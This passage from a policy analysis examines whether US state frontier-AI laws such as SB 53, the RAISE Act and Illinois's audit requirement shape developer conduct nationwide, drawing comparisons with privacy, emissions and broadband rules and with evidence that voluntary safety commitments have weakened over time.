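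**Consumer privacy.** Since January 2020, Californians have had a legal right to see and delete the data that many companies hold about them, and to stop its sale. Microsoft announced in 2019 that it would give the core rights to customers throughout the United States. Many other companies offered them only to Californians, which is easy to do by asking where someone lives. The GDPR didn't lead to uniform treatment either. Shortly before it took effect in 2018, Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish terms of service to its American ones, which kept them outside the law's reach. These examples show that large companies will treat people differently by location when it is cheap enough, but not what share of companies complied everywhere.

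The cost of treating one state separately seems to explain most of the difference. A company can limit privacy rights to one state with an address check. Building two kinds of exhaust system costs more, but carmakers managed it. Training a second frontier model for the other 49 states would cost far more than either and gain the developer very little. On this point, a state AI law will probably reach further than the broadband record suggests.

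The argument is weaker for duties that don't apply to the model itself. A developer can send an incident report only to New York, or offer an anonymous reporting channel only to its staff in California. It can also avoid a law by staying under the thresholds, a risk that Brookings says some observers have raised. A company that stayed just under 10^26 operations would escape the duties of a frontier developer in all three states. Because it would release the same model everywhere, the effect of avoiding the laws would be national, as it is with compliance, and people everywhere would get the less regulated model.

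European law, rather than state law, could also explain uniform behaviour across the states. CSIS points out that the European Union's strictest duties for general-purpose models start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' threshold. They cover more risks, including large-scale manipulation, and more kinds of incident, including serious cybersecurity breaches that hurt nobody. A company that sells in Europe and runs a single safety programme would probably design it around the European rules. Much of what it does in Texas might then result more from European law than from California's. Illinois's audit would be the clearest exception, because Europe lets developers avoid outside evaluation in some circumstances.

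The best-documented spread of frontier-AI rules so far has been from one legislature to another. *The new frontier*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, calls New York's rewriting of the RAISE Act a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect". Emissions rules spread similarly, through states that adopted California's text, but with AI no state needed federal permission to copy.

### What compliance changes

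When SB 53 was still a bill, Senator Wiener's office said it "codifies these voluntary commitments", meaning the safety-testing promises that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. If so, the law may be like a ban on blocking websites for companies that had no plans to block any. Developers would comply everywhere, and very little would change.

This objection is weak because the voluntary promises have not been stable. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, who had to act, what triggered the duty or how strong the duty was. Three quarters of the changes he traced weakened or removed a commitment.

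Zhu then checked whether companies' own accounts of their revisions disclosed each material change. For 30 percent of these changes, the account didn't mention even the type of commitment affected. For another 34 percent, it mentioned the type but left out what had changed or in which direction. Companies were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. Their accounts left out at least one of these details for 70 percent of the weakenings and 52 percent of the strengthenings.

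The coding needs some caution because a Claude model did the first pass, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study. Zhu reviewed about a third of the results individually, and no second person coded them independently. Most of his changes to the disputed cases made the companies look more open than the model had, which is reassuring.

Voluntary promises were therefore weakening, and a law could make a difference just by slowing this down. SB 53 requires developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, but Zhu objects that a justification explains why a document changed without listing what changed. Anthropic's compliance framework does include an itemized list of changes, covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but the company has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers can't check the list against them.

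AI companies' safety practices were also uneven before the law, which leaves more room for change than there was in broadband. Most home internet providers were already treating traffic equally when the state bans arrived. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index of AI companies, cited by CSIS, only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks.

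The bigger problem is finding out whether anything has changed. Anyone with a phone could use the Wehe app to test whether a carrier was slowing YouTube, but nobody outside OpenAI can run a similar test of whether its staff follow its security procedures. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement has to start from press reports, whistleblowers or the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) describes what the public gets as "disclosure of intent".

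It can be unclear which models the law covers. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of notable models, listed only three trained with more than 10^26 operations, all from xAI and OpenAI. Yet Anthropic had already published a framework to comply with SB 53. Incidents are even harder to count. KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, asked how often models in development had "gone rogue" at companies that chose not to mention it, and noted that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could answer.

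Developers' responses to California's AB 2013, which requires summaries of training data, give an early idea of what they do when outsiders can't check. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all posted disclosures, which varied in detail. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to Search to Gemini, saying that its datasets "may include" copyrighted material. A novelist would learn almost nothing from it about whether Google had trained on her book. Companies might write their safety frameworks just as vaguely.

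Net neutrality rules were also easier to follow in good faith. Providers had worked under the FCC's bans for three years before the repeal, and engineers know what blocking a website means. There is no agreed standard for an adequate safety framework. The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify*, whose lead writer was Scott Singer, lists decisions that California still has to make, including how detailed the frameworks must be and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive. Demanding requirements could make the law constrain what companies do instead of only adding paperwork, while lax ones would be hard to tighten once companies had built their procedures around them.

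The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, judged it too early to assess in detail how SB 53 and similar rules would affect companies' risk management or actual harm. Ten months later there is still no good measure of either. The fourth step is the least certain, and the broadband evidence gives little reason for confidence in it.

### A blocking ban, a price cap and a yearly audit

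Three state rules show why some spread and others don't: Washington's ban on blocking websites, New York's cap on broadband prices for poor households, and Illinois's requirement for yearly safety audits.

| | Ban on blocking | Price cap | Yearly audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a federal agency displace it by regulation? | No, while broadband stays in Title I | No, while broadband stays in Title I | No agency has the power |
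| Main legal or political threat | Conditions on broadband money | Conditions on broadband money | An act of Congress |
| Cost of extending it to another state | Almost nothing | Lost revenue from every household that signs up | Almost nothing |
| Does it change conduct? | Very little | Yes, inside the state, if the state enforces it | Depends on what the developer has promised |
| Can outsiders detect a breach? | Easily | Prices yes, obstacles to signing up less so | Mainly through the auditor's report |

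Companies were already doing what the blocking ban required, in every state. The price cap, by contrast, requires companies to give up revenue, but they can limit the loss to New York by checking customers' addresses. The cap may therefore help thousands of families in New York while doing nothing for families in Ohio.

The audit requirement could spread beyond the state that imposes it, although broadband alone might suggest that state rules spread only when they ask for very little. An audit costs the developer money and exposes its work to an outsider, but the cost doesn't grow with the number of customers. The auditor examines one company and one framework, which covers the models used in every state, so Texans would get much of the benefit without the developer deciding to extend it to them. The same would be true of most rules about how companies train, test or secure a model, including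 much stricter ones.

How much they would benefit depends on the framework the auditor checks. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights warns that some developers' promises are too vague to check, such as one company's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input". An auditor can't fail a company for not doing something it only said it might do. A developer that expects an audit has a reason to make more vague promises, and Zhu's findings suggest that companies already tend to loosen their commitments over time. Illinois could counter this by setting a minimum standard for frameworks, as the NYU center wants states to do.

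The trade groups that opposed the audit objected that there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. The center replies that the duties to have a framework and to have it audited both begin in 2028, which leaves time to develop all three. It also suggests that the state's emergency agency publish guidance on what an adequate audit involves.

Other states may not follow Illinois in requiring audits. New York and California both removed audit requirements from their bills after industry opposition, and CSIS thinks a similar clause in a Michigan bill could be removed too. If Michigan keeps the clause and copies Illinois's terms, one auditor's report might satisfy both states. If it writes different terms, developers would have to pay for two audits of the same framework, and they would finally have a conflict between state laws to take to Congress.
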